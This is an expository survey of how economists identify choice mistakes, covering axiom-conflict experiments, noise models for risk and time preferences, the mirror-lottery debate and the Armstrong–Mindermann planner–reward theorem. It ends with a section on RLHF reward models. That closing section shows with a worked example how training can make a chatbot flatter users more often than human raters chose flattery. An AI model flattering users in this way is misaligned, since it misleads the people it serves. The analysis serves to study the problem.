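An experimenter can point out a possible mistake and let the person decide whether it was one, instead of guessing. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first said whether they would like each of several abstract rules to choose between lotteries for them. They then made 33 choices between actual lotteries, many of which earlier researchers had used to catch people breaking these rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and a choice they had made, and could change the choice, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine how much money they received.

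One of the rules was contraction consistency, which Sen's cake eater violates by always choosing the second-largest slice. Suppose a participant accepts this rule, then chooses a 20% chance of $10 when the other options are a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. Without the $7 option, she chooses the 40% chance of $6. The rule doesn't show which choice was wrong, but she can resolve the conflict by changing one of them.

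Participants accepted the six main rules about 85% of the time. To catch people who agree to anything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", and participants rarely accepted these. But accepting a rule didn't make people any more likely to obey it.

The table shows how people responded to the conflicts. In the few remaining cases, they either changed something without resolving the conflict or changed both the rule and the choices.

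| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six main rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Contraction consistency | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposites of the main rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Dominance means choosing one lottery over another if, for any amount, it offers a better chance of winning at least that much. Independence means that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or a pear to a coin toss for a banana or a pear.

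Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. Their key assumption is that people's final decisions are closer to what they want, because by then they know more about what the rules imply. This is similar to Ferreira's idea of confirmed choices, except that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants confront a specific contradiction and have money at stake. It seems convincing for contraction consistency, where people resolved nearly four-fifths of the conflicts by changing their choices and almost nobody gave up the rule.

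It is less convincing for dominance. This was the most popular rule, accepted by 90% of participants, but they left half of their conflicts with it unresolved even after an explanation. Perhaps they didn't follow the explanation, or didn't think changing their answers was worth the effort. People left more conflicts unresolved late in the experiment than early on, although the difference was clear only in a version where they faced more conflicts. Economists are most confident in calling dominated choices mistakes, as with the health plans, so it is awkward that people so often failed to correct them.

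A second experiment, with 500 people online, tested only independence and its opposite, and it raises a more serious doubt. When people's choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices 31% of the time and gave up the rule 24% of the time. When their choices conflicted with the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. If people revise their choices just as readily to fit a rule that makes no sense, the revisions are poor evidence that the original choices were mistakes. Some participants may have been following whatever rule was on the screen. Those who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their choices to fit independence than to give it up, while high scorers were about equally likely to do either.

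Older evidence also suggests caution about independence. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky reported that many people continued to violate a version of independence even after reading arguments in its favor. The combined figure of 47% therefore hides a large difference between rules. In 2026, Varaine reproduced and replicated the 2022 study to examine the rules separately.

Another concern is how much an experimenter can explain without telling people what to think. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, point out that the few experiments on this question since 2010 have all involved some "education" or "preaching". A participant who changes her choice after a lesson may have understood something new, or she may have learned which answer sounds rational. If she keeps her choice, she may have missed the point, or she may have understood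 the rule and decided it isn't a good one, in which case the economist should question the rule instead of her choice.

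## How assumptions about random error change measured risk and time preferences (2011–2026)

People often answer differently when they face the same choice between gambles twice, even if nobody explains anything to them in between. Economists measuring how much someone dislikes risk therefore need a noise model, an assumption about how random error turns preferences into choice probabilities. Two common noise models can give very different estimates of the same person's risk aversion.

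### Errors in utility and errors in taste

Suppose a person can choose between €50 for sure and an even chance of €100 or €10. Economists often summarize her attitude to such choices in one number, r, her relative risk aversion. The utility of m euros is m^(1−r)/(1−r), or log m when r = 1, and she values a gamble at its average utility. If r = 0, she cares only about the average payout, so the gamble is as good to her as €55 for sure. If r = 1, it is as good as about €32. She prefers the gamble to the sure €50 if r is below about 0.22.

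An additive-error model adds a separate random error to the utility of each option, and the person takes whichever total is higher. The most popular version leads to the logit rule, which researchers also use when they train AI systems on human choices. With a scale of 1, the chance that she takes the gamble is

1/(1 + e^(−D)),

where D is the utility of the gamble minus the utility of €50.

A random-parameter model puts the error in r instead. Each time she chooses, she draws a value of r around her usual one and follows it exactly, so she takes the gamble whenever that value is below 0.22. The last column of the table assumes that r follows a logistic distribution with a precision of 2.5.

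| Usual r | Sure amount as good as the gamble | Chance of gambling, error in utility | Chance of gambling, error in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €55 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | €43 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 1 | €32 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 2 | €18 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The gamble gets steadily less attractive as r rises, but in the additive model the chance of taking it falls and then rises again.

Whether her gambles are mistakes also depends on the model. Suppose r = 0.5 and she gambles on about three occasions in ten. In the additive model, each of these choices is a mistake, because she gives up €50 for a gamble worth €43 to her. In the random-parameter model, she is less averse to risk on those occasions, so gambling is right for her.

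### Why very cautious people seem to take chances

At r = 2, the utility of €50 is −0.02 and the utility of the gamble is −0.055. This person would prefer even €19 for sure to the gamble. But the utility difference of 0.035 is tiny compared with errors on a scale of 1, so the model predicts that she will choose the €50 only slightly more than half the time. Multiplying all her utilities by 100 would not change her preferences, but it would change her choice probabilities, because the errors would stay the same size.

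Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, analyzed this problem and proposed a remedy called contextual utility, which divides D by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes on offer. For the four values of r in the table, this gives 0.06, −0.07, −0.20 and −0.39, so the chance of gambling falls steadily.

*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester 2018) analyzes the flaw more generally and extends the analysis to choices over time. In an earlier version, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) prove that the flaw affects every pair of gambles in which bold people prefer one and cautious people the other. For such a pair, D is negative for cautious people but, with the usual utility functions, approaches zero as r grows. D must therefore rise at some point, and the chance of gambling rises with it. The argument assumes only that the errors are independent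 and equally variable, so it isn't limited to the logit rule. Apesteguia and Ballester also show that contextual utility can fail when the gambles involve more than three outcomes.

The same frequency of gambling can therefore fit two attitudes to risk. Someone who gambles 39% of the time could have an r of 0.28 or 1. Also, with a scale of 1, the model's predicted chance of gambling never falls below 27%. So if someone gambled only 10% of the time, the best-fitting r would be about 0.5, however much she disliked risk.

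Observing more choices helps, because if we offered €40 instead of €50, the person with an r of 0.28 would gamble about 95% of the time and the person with an r of 1 only 44%. But the estimates can still be wrong. Apesteguia and Ballester applied both models to 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults in an earlier experiment. The estimated r for the whole group was 0.66 with additive errors and 0.75 with random parameters. For the most cautious fifth, the estimates were about 1.5 and 1.9. Nobody knows the true values, but the gap is larger for the most cautious people, as the theory predicts.

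### What the alternatives cost

In a random-parameter model, a more risk-averse person always has a lower chance of gambling, because fewer of the values of r (her risk aversion) that she might draw are below the point of indifference. But the model also implies that nobody takes an option that is worse at every value of r, and real people sometimes do. The usual fix is to add a "tremble", a small probability that a person does the opposite of what she prefers. A tremble is as likely when the mistake costs €1,000 as when it costs one cent, which is hard to believe.

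Sung and Wincelberg (2026) add in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that the model is unhelpful for some simple comparisons. Everyone who dislikes risk prefers €55 for sure to our gamble, because €55 is the gamble's average payout. If r never drops below zero, the model therefore predicts that they all take the €55 every time, although we might expect the least cautious to gamble more often than the rest.

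Sung and Wincelberg show that, with the standard utility functions, letting some people be noisier than others does not solve the problem with additive errors. In their example, Anne is more risk averse (r = 0.8) than Bob (r = 0.3), and Bob's choices are noisier. Offered $8 for sure or an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the sure amount 60% of the time and Bob 57%. When all the amounts triple, the figures become 62% and 65%, so Bob now looks more cautious. This happens because tripling the stakes multiplies a utility difference by 3^(1−r), which is 1.25 for Anne but 2.16 for Bob, while their errors stay the same size.

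Sung and Wincelberg prove that such reversals always occur somewhere, whatever form each person's noise takes and even if it varies smoothly between menus. They recommend different utility functions, such as mixtures of two standard ones, which avoid the reversals when the noise depends only on utility differences.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, think some of this criticism goes too far, because it isn't always clear that a more cautious person should choose the safer gamble more often. Suppose two gambles both have a 50% chance of paying €10. Otherwise, the safer one pays €50, and the other pays €20 or €80 with equal chances. An extremely cautious person cares mostly about the €10, which both gambles share, so she has little reason to prefer either. On this view, some additive-error models are acceptable, including one that compares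 the sure amounts people find as good as each gamble.

### Impatient people who seem willing to wait

The same problem arises with discounting. Apesteguia and Ballester imagine someone who receives $15,000 a year and can choose between an extra $5,000 in year 5 and an extra $6,000 in year 10. She should wait for the larger bonus only if her discount rate is below about 4% a year. If we measure money in thousands of dollars and use the logit rule with a scale of 1, the chance that she waits is 73% at a rate of zero and 26% at 19%. But it rises back to 46% at a rate of 100%, because someone that impatient sees almost no value in either bonus, so the model predicts that she chooses nearly at random.

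The problem disappears when the earlier payment is immediate, because the discount rate doesn't affect the value of money today. The problem also matters little in typical experiments. In the Danish data on choices over time, the chance of waiting would start to rise only at discount rates above 425% a year, and the two noise models gave almost the same estimates of the discount rate, 27% and 26%. Delaying the earlier payment from one month to five years, with the same gap between payments, would lower that threshold to 24%.

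### When carelessness looks like caution

Errors can also create a false link between risk aversion and other traits. Suppose everyone values our gamble at €45, and an experimenter finds this out by offering a list of sure amounts and seeing where people stop preferring the gamble. Someone who answers carefully half the time and picks a random point on the list the other half will give different averages on different lists:

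| Sure amounts on the list | Average random answer | Average for this person |
|---|---|---|
| €10 to €60 | €35 | €40 |
| €40 to €90 | €65 | €55 |

Careless people look more risk averse than careful ones on the first list and less risk averse on the second. If people who do worse on cognitive tests also answer more carelessly, the experimenter can find that cognitive ability goes with either more or less risk aversion, depending on the list.

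Ola Andersson and his coauthors showed this in 2016 with a large sample of the Danish population. Earlier experiments had suggested that people with higher cognitive ability were less averse to risk. Andersson and his coauthors produced both negative and positive correlations between ability and risk aversion by changing the choices so that random answers pushed the estimates in different directions. They concluded that ability was related to random choice rather than to attitudes to risk. Some of the link found in other studies could be real, but researchers can't tell from a single list of choices.

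### Using response times

Even which option a person appears to prefer can depend on the noise model. Suppose an office worker values an apple one unit of utility more than candy on 60% of days, and values the candy three units more on the other 40%. She chooses the apple more often, but on average she values the candy 0.6 units more. An economist who assumed symmetric errors would conclude that she prefers the apple.

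In *Time Will Tell* (2021), Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer use response times to avoid that assumption. They suppose that people decide faster when the difference in utility is larger. We can then infer that she prefers apples if, for every time limit, she chose the apple at least as often as the candy in the decisions she made within that limit. Here the candy's lead, when it has one, is larger than the apple's, so her quickest choices are all candy. The condition fails, so we don't wrongly infer that she prefers apples, but we can't infer that she prefers candy either. Liu and Netzer's test for happiness surveys relies on the same idea.

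The method requires repeated choices by the same person or by people with the same tastes. It also treats average utility as the true preference, which one might question if a person's tastes really change from day to day. It cannot by itself distinguish the two gamblers who take the risk 39% of the time. They have the same utility differences and errors in the additive model, so their response times should match too.

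### Valuing boxes with no risk in them

All these models assume that people have attitudes to risk and that errors obscure them. Oprea's *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024) asked whether much of what economists measure as an attitude to risk is instead a response to the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth.

In one task, participants valued a set of 100 boxes, 90 with $25 inside and 10 with nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter would open one box at random and pay what it contained. In the "mirror" version, the experimenter would pay the average of all the boxes, which was exactly $22.50. Since the mirror involved no risk, any other valuation of it was a mistake, whatever the participant's risk preferences.

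Experiments with lotteries usually find a fourfold pattern. People pay more than the average payout for a small chance of a gain, but less than that for a large chance. They also pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of a loss, but less than that to avoid a large chance. In addition, they tend to give losses more weight than equal gains. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes these patterns.

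In Oprea's main experiment, with 184 people, the fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was about 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns more strongly in one task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors. Among students playing for five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was 54% as strong. Oprea concludes that such behavior reveals little about people's tastes for risk and that economists shouldn't treat it as a guide to welfare.

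### Complex or confusing?

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* and attributed the original result to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The median participant who made no errors valued mirrors correctly but valued lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts.

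Uri Simonsohn explained on the blog Data Colada how confusion could produce Oprea's results. A 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, so most answers on a list from $0 to $25 are too high, while for a 90% chance most are too low. People who answer at random will therefore show the fourfold pattern in both lotteries and mirrors, which also makes their behavior in the two tasks correlate. In Oprea's experiments, 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

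Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to train participants, who made fewer errors as they went along. Among participants who made no errors, average valuations of mirrors still followed the fourfold pattern and still correlated strongly with valuations of lotteries.

Neither the average nor the median can show for certain whether the pattern is noise or a systematic mistake. A minority of random answers can pull an average toward the middle of the scale, so the pattern in the averages could still be noise. Such answers have little effect on a median, but a median also hides any systematic mistake that fewer than half of people make. Simple choices between two options avoid the pull toward the middle, but the evidence from them conflicts. Data Colada describes an experiment by George Wu in which people treated lotteries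 and mirrors very differently, while Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated the two almost identically.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can make these mistakes when no risk is involved but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the patterns were rational or unique to risk, and complexity may partly explain them. Much of this disagreement is about the word "preference", which Oprea uses for the ranking that matters for welfare and many economists use for whatever people choose. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea also denies having rejected prospect theory, which has always been a description of behavior. Their views on welfare are closer than they sound, because Wakker would also remove these patterns from people's choices before using those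 choices to judge what is good for them.

### Delay, confidence and the limits of mirrors

Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Oprea applied the same idea to time. They had people value sums that shrank repeatedly but that the experimenters would pay at once instead of after a delay. For example, $100 that loses 4% of its value twelve times is worth about $61. People's errors resembled the usual anomalies in choices over time, including extreme impatience over short delays. This can happen if people subtract too much for a few steps and too little for many. Someone who treats delays the same way will seem biased toward the present even if she isn't.

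Enke and his coauthors also found the anomalies more often among people who were unsure of their answers. De Clippel and three coauthors studied people who avoid gambles with unknown odds and people who avoid compound lotteries, in which the prize is a ticket for another lottery. They found that the two aversions go together mainly among people who find compound lotteries complex.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether mirrors and confidence ratings can identify mistakes, using more than 74,000 decisions by over 4,000 people. It examines aversion to small risks and the common ratio effect, in which people change their choice when the chances of winning both prizes shrink by the same factor. For example, someone may prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.

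These patterns were mistakes when judged by similar choices without risk, but when judged by confidence, the mistakes were the choices that did not show them. Low confidence was hard to interpret, because people often reported it when they were nearly indifferent or didn't know whether a gamble would pay off.

The similarity between risky and riskless choices also depended heavily on confusion. When Bernheim and colleagues made the absence of risk more obvious, or looked only at people who understood it, both patterns remained strong in risky choices but became much weaker in riskless ones. This is evidence against attributing most aversion to small risks to bad arithmetic. It doesn't prove that the aversion is a preference, because their check for specific misunderstandings also missed many plainly wrong riskless choices, and it may miss even more mistakes when there is risk.

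## The planner–reward theorem compared with the economic results (2017–2018)

A noise model limits how far a person's choices can depart from her preferences. Without any such limit, we can't infer anything from her choices about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which appeared in 2018 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer observes how someone acts and infers a reward function, a numerical description of what that person values.

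### Splitting behavior into values and a planner

In the planner–reward model, a person moves between states and takes one of a finite number of actions in each. A policy π lists the action she takes in every state. A reward function R gives every action in every state a value between −1 and 1. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains everything about how she reasons, including her biases and her ignorance. The observer sees the policy and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

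Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that it already knows the whole policy. It can predict what she would do in any situation and has nothing more to learn from watching her. Their Theorem 1 nevertheless implies that it cannot rule out any values at all:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner with p(R) = π for every reward function R. For example, suppose a worker always takes candy instead of an apple. The planner "take the candy" produces this choice whether the worker loves candy, hates it, or only cares about going home early.

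Three of the pairs that fit any policy are especially simple:

- The person values nothing, and her planner produces the policy anyway.
- She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy has her do and 0 for everything else.
- She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the rewards are the negatives of those in the second pair.

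On the second account everything she does is right, and on the third it is all as wrong as possible. Economists already knew of similar constructions for all three. A constant utility function fits any record of purchases, and so does Reny's function, which assigns 1 to every basket the consumer bought and 0 to the rest. Rubinstein and Salant's person who always chooses what makes them least happy resembles the third pair. Armstrong and Mindermann add that every pair has an opposite, because we can reverse the sign of any reward function and have the planner reverse it back.

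Choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not reliably rule out these accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the signs in a sensible account also takes only a few lines. But program length depends on the programming language, and someone could make the true pair the simplest by inventing a language in which the single character 0 stands for it. The result therefore applies only to languages that can briefly express basic steps, such as finding the largest number in a list. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account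 is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify, for instance, why an arbitrary number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Anyone who acts without knowing the reward function risks a loss. Suppose an AI system has to give someone either cake or death, knowing only that one is worth 1 to them and the other −1. A wrong guess loses 2 compared with the right one. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average whichever is true, and no other policy guarantees a smaller average loss. Tom Everitt and his coauthors proved in 2017 that, whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. In 2018, a NeurIPS referee thought that the first part of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper added little to this theorem, and that its argument about simplicity was the important contribution.

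### Four readings of one choice

Kőszegi and Rabin's example of a person who chooses cake over a painful death shows how the planner–reward theorem differs from their own result. We can explain her choice in at least four ways:

| Reading | What she values | Was taking the cake a mistake? | Would she be better off if death were the only option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks what she values most | cake above death | no | no |
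| She picks what she values least | death above cake | yes | yes |
| She takes the cake whatever she values | could be anything | unknown | unknown |
| She picks the best option on the menu, but the menu affects her | unavoidable death above cake, and cake above a death she could have avoided | no | yes |

The last reading, Kőszegi and Rabin's, keeps the planner of the first reading and changes only the utility function. We can also express it in Armstrong and Mindermann's model, because rewards there depend on the state, which can include the menu. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's result, if we know that a person is rational, we still know that she chose the best option on the menu she faced. The second and third readings change the planner as well, and with this extra freedom we can no longer draw that conclusion.

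The last three readings of this choice are implausible, but each has a believable counterpart when someone takes candy instead of an apple. She may have given in to a craving that works against her aims, she may take candy every day out of habit, or she may wish that nobody had offered it.

### Inferring utility from choices over time

The economic result most formally similar to the theorem concerns dynamic discrete choice, in which people repeatedly choose among a few actions that affect their later situations. John Rust showed in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, that behavior does not identify utility in these models without further assumptions. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that the two fields developed nearly the same mathematics separately. Both usually assume that people maximize rewards over time,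 apart from some randomness.

To recover the rewards, an economist usually fixes three things in advance. The first is the discount factor β, the weight a person gives to tomorrow compared with today. Suppose an apple comes with a voucher worth €2 tomorrow, and each euro is worth one unit of utility when the worker spends it. Under the logit rule with a scale of 1, the logarithm of the odds that she takes the apple instead of candy is

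u(apple) − u(candy) + 2β.

If she takes each snack half the time, this sum is zero. She may like the snacks equally and ignore tomorrow (β = 0), or she may like candy two units more and care about tomorrow as much as today (β = 1). *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) states the general result that choice probabilities alone cannot separate the discount factor from current payoffs unless we restrict preferences.

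We can separate them in this example by raising the voucher to €4. If she now takes the apple 73% of the time, the log odds have risen from 0 to 1, so β is one half and she likes candy one unit more than the apple. This works because the voucher changes what she gets tomorrow without changing how the snacks taste today. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) describes restrictions of this kind as closer to the reasoning in applied work than Magnac and Thesmar's condition.

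The economist also has to know the distribution of the random errors. Without any voucher, taking the apple 73% of the time implies an advantage of one unit under the logit rule. If the difference between the two errors instead follows a standard normal distribution, the advantage is about 0.6 units.

The third requirement is a reference action whose utility the economist knows in every state. Suppose someone chooses among three actions in each of ten states. There are 30 utilities to find but only 20 independent choice probabilities, since the three probabilities in each state must add up to one. Fixing the utility of one action in each state leaves 20 unknown utilities. Rawat and Rust explain that we can solve for these once we know the discount factor and people's beliefs about the future.

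Getting the reference action wrong can do harm. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to wear a coat on a cold day. The coat is uncomfortable, which lowers her utility by 1. Without it, she has a 50% chance of spending tomorrow ill in bed, which would lower her utility by 4. If she doesn't discount the future, going without the coat lowers her expected utility by 2, so wearing it is better by 1.

Suppose an economist sets the utility of a day in bed to zero. To explain her choices, the economist must conclude that illness doesn't bother her and that she likes wearing the coat for its own sake, by 1 unit. This account fits her behavior exactly as well as the true one. If a vaccine removes the risk of illness, she will usually leave the coat at home, but the economist will predict no change in her behavior.

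Rawat and Rust give the general formula behind such cases. If the reward function r fits someone's choices, so does

r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The function h can assign any number to each state, and E is the average over the states that might come next. In the example, h is −4 for being ill and 0 otherwise. If there is no later state, the formula just subtracts the same number from every option in the current one. A shift of this kind is also enough to prove Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem, with menus in place of states.

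Observing people in different environments can help identify their rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and coauthors that two environments are enough to identify rewards up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ sufficiently between them. Seeing the woman's choices after the vaccine would expose the economist's error. But someone who enjoys both coats and illness, and always leans towards the option she likes less, would make the same choices as the woman both before and after the vaccine. No number of new environments can rule out this possibility, and the proof excludes it only by assuming that the person maximizes her rewards.

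Economists have treated parts of the planner as unknown and still drawn inferences from choices. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) allows for a present bias of unknown size. It uses restrictions on utility to identify the bias and the ordinary discount factor, after which a unique set of utilities fits the choices. The inference can also go in the other direction, from an assumed goal to beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game and uses the direction of the serves to infer the server's beliefs about what will succeed.

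### What each theorem fixes and leaves free

Published comparisons between economics and inverse reinforcement learning mostly concern the case where people are rational. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes revealed preference theory as similar in spirit to inverse reinforcement learning and notes that economists working on the theory have made little use of the newer methods. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) applies Afriat's theorem to radar systems, treating a radar's inputs as prices and its responses as purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss Samuelson only briefly. They call revealed preference the most explicit attempt to derive values from behavior, but object that a person who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

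The following comparison goes beyond what these papers offer:

| Result | What we observe | What we assume | What remains open | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat | prices and purchases | the consumer maximizes utility, and more is better | much of the ranking | purchases from more budgets, in some cases |
| Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu | total demand | each consumer maximizes utility | who the consumers are | individual incomes or endowments |
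| Kőszegi and Rabin | choices from every menu | the person maximizes utility | how the menu itself affects her | assuming that it doesn't, or measuring happiness |
| Rust; Magnac and Thesmar | how often she takes each action in each state | she maximizes utility, apart from random errors | her utility and discount factor | a known discount factor, error distribution and reference action |
| Armstrong and Mindermann | her action in every state | nothing about her rationality | her values and her planner | an assumption about either one |

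Afriat's theorem is the only one of these results that provides a test a consumer can fail. The fruit shopper who bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive failed because we assumed that only the fruit mattered, not the day. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, Monday and Tuesday can be different states with different rewards, so the same shopper can be a perfect maximizer. If we require one ranking for both days but allow any planner, the shopper's choices still fit the model, because one of the purchases may have been a mistake.

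The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem is less discouraging than the planner–reward theorem because economists can recover some of the missing information by observing individuals. The planner–reward theorem already assumes that the observer knows all of the agent's behavior, so if the planner is unconstrained, further observation can't help identify the reward.

*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) combines uncertainty about what is best for people with uncertainty about how rationally they choose. Suppose a government can require treatment A for everyone, require treatment B for everyone, or let people choose. It knows that A would work for 60% of people and B for 50%, but not how many people would do well with both. If everyone chooses as well as possible, free choice works for between 60% and 100% of people. If everyone chooses as badly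 as possible, it works only for those who would do well with both, between 10% and 50%. So the government can know exactly how well each requirement would work and still not know whether to impose one.

Measures of happiness partly solve Kőszegi and Rabin's problem. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a 2002 study by Gruber and Mullainathan, who found that people likely to smoke were happier where tobacco taxes were higher. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that such evidence lets us judge a tax without deciding whether smoking is a mistake. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, however, answering a survey is just another action. We can learn from the answer only if we assume something about the planner, for example that people try to report their feelings truthfully.

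More specific assumptions about the planner can also make it possible to infer values from choices. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) shows that ordinary choice data can identify welfare if people depart from rationality in one particular way. The result is useful when independent evidence supports that assumption.

We could also look inside the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. These aims are opposites here, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior. But we would still need to know what the parts of the program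 represent, which is much harder to find out for a human brain.

### Does parsimony favor the right explanation?

Kőszegi and Rabin attribute a person's bets on tails after a run of heads to the gambler's fallacy, partly because this is simpler than assuming a special taste for such bets. This may seem to conflict with the claim that we cannot use simplicity to infer what people want.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the planner–reward paper, separates two uses of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories. It can be used to choose between theories that fit the evidence so far but may disagree about future evidence, or between theories that will always agree. An example of the second use is rejecting the claim that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists can ignore the angels because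 their calculations will be the same either way. But two theories of a person's values can predict the same behavior and still imply opposite advice for anyone who wants to help that person, so the choice between them matters.

Kőszegi and Rabin mostly use parsimony in the first way. Their theory predicts bets for fruit as well as for money, so we can test it by offering the person new bets. Armstrong and Mindermann start with a policy that already covers every possible bet, so there are no new predictions to test.

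Parsimony helps much less when theories always predict the same choices. A gambler might think tails is due, want to lose money, and always pick the bet she likes least. She would make the same bets as someone who believes the gambler's fallacy and wants to win, and her description is hardly any longer. Kőszegi and Rabin exclude her by assuming that people prefer more money to less. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it expresses a view about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They suggest that people must share many such assumptions, since we often agree about each other's mistakes.

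The two papers are compatible. Parsimony can help once we have assumed enough about what people want, but it can't replace those assumptions. The assumption about money is safe, but others are more doubtful. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest assuming that hungry people correctly judge what food is worth to them at that moment. They add that people may judge impulsive consumption better when the impulse is absent. Suppose an Amsterdam worker ordered an apple and then took chocolate instead. The first assumption favors the chocolate if we think she took it because she was hungry, and the second favors the apple if we think she acted on impulse. Neither assumption is noticeably simpler than the other.

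A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a more extreme pair of examples. An AI system might conclude that a person drinks coffee only because of some weakness and would really prefer not to. It might equally conclude that the person is mistaken in never having tried heroin, since people who try it behave as though they want more. Most of us would immediately reject the second conclusion because of what we know about heroin and what we think makes a life go well, even though the theory behind it is no more complicated than the one about coffee.

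## Learning preferences for AI systems from human choices (2017–2026)

The planner–reward theorem leaves the planner unspecified, but engineers who train AI systems on human choices have to assume something about how people err. Most assume that the errors are random.

Chatbot developers rely on human choices because nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the chatbot on their choices. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paul Christiano and his coauthors showed in 2017 that a computer could learn tasks from such comparisons.

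### From comparisons to rewards

The developers first fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a numerical score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit rule applied to pairs. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, a rater chooses the first with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

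Training adjusts the rewards until the raters' actual choices are as likely as possible.

Suppose a user has written a dull poem. One answer praises it, another points out its faults, and raters pick the praise 70% of the time. The formula matches that rate when the reward for the praise is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the reward for the criticism.

The Bradley–Terry model treats the other 30% of choices as random departures from a ranking that puts praise first. But perhaps the raters would choose the criticism 60% of the time if they thought carefully about what would help the user. That would be a gap of −0.41, and the pleasant tone would have added about 1.25 in favor of the praise. Only the sum, 0.85, can be estimated from the comparisons, and it would be the same if the raters had thought carefully and really valued the praise. More comparisons of this kind would make the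 estimate of 0.85 more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

Developers then train the chatbot to earn high rewards without straying too far from its original behavior. In the idealized version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. If the chatbot originally praised half of all dull poems, it will praise 70% of them when β is 1 and 93% when β is 3. The chatbot can therefore flatter users more often than the raters chose flattery.

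### How much do raters favor agreement?

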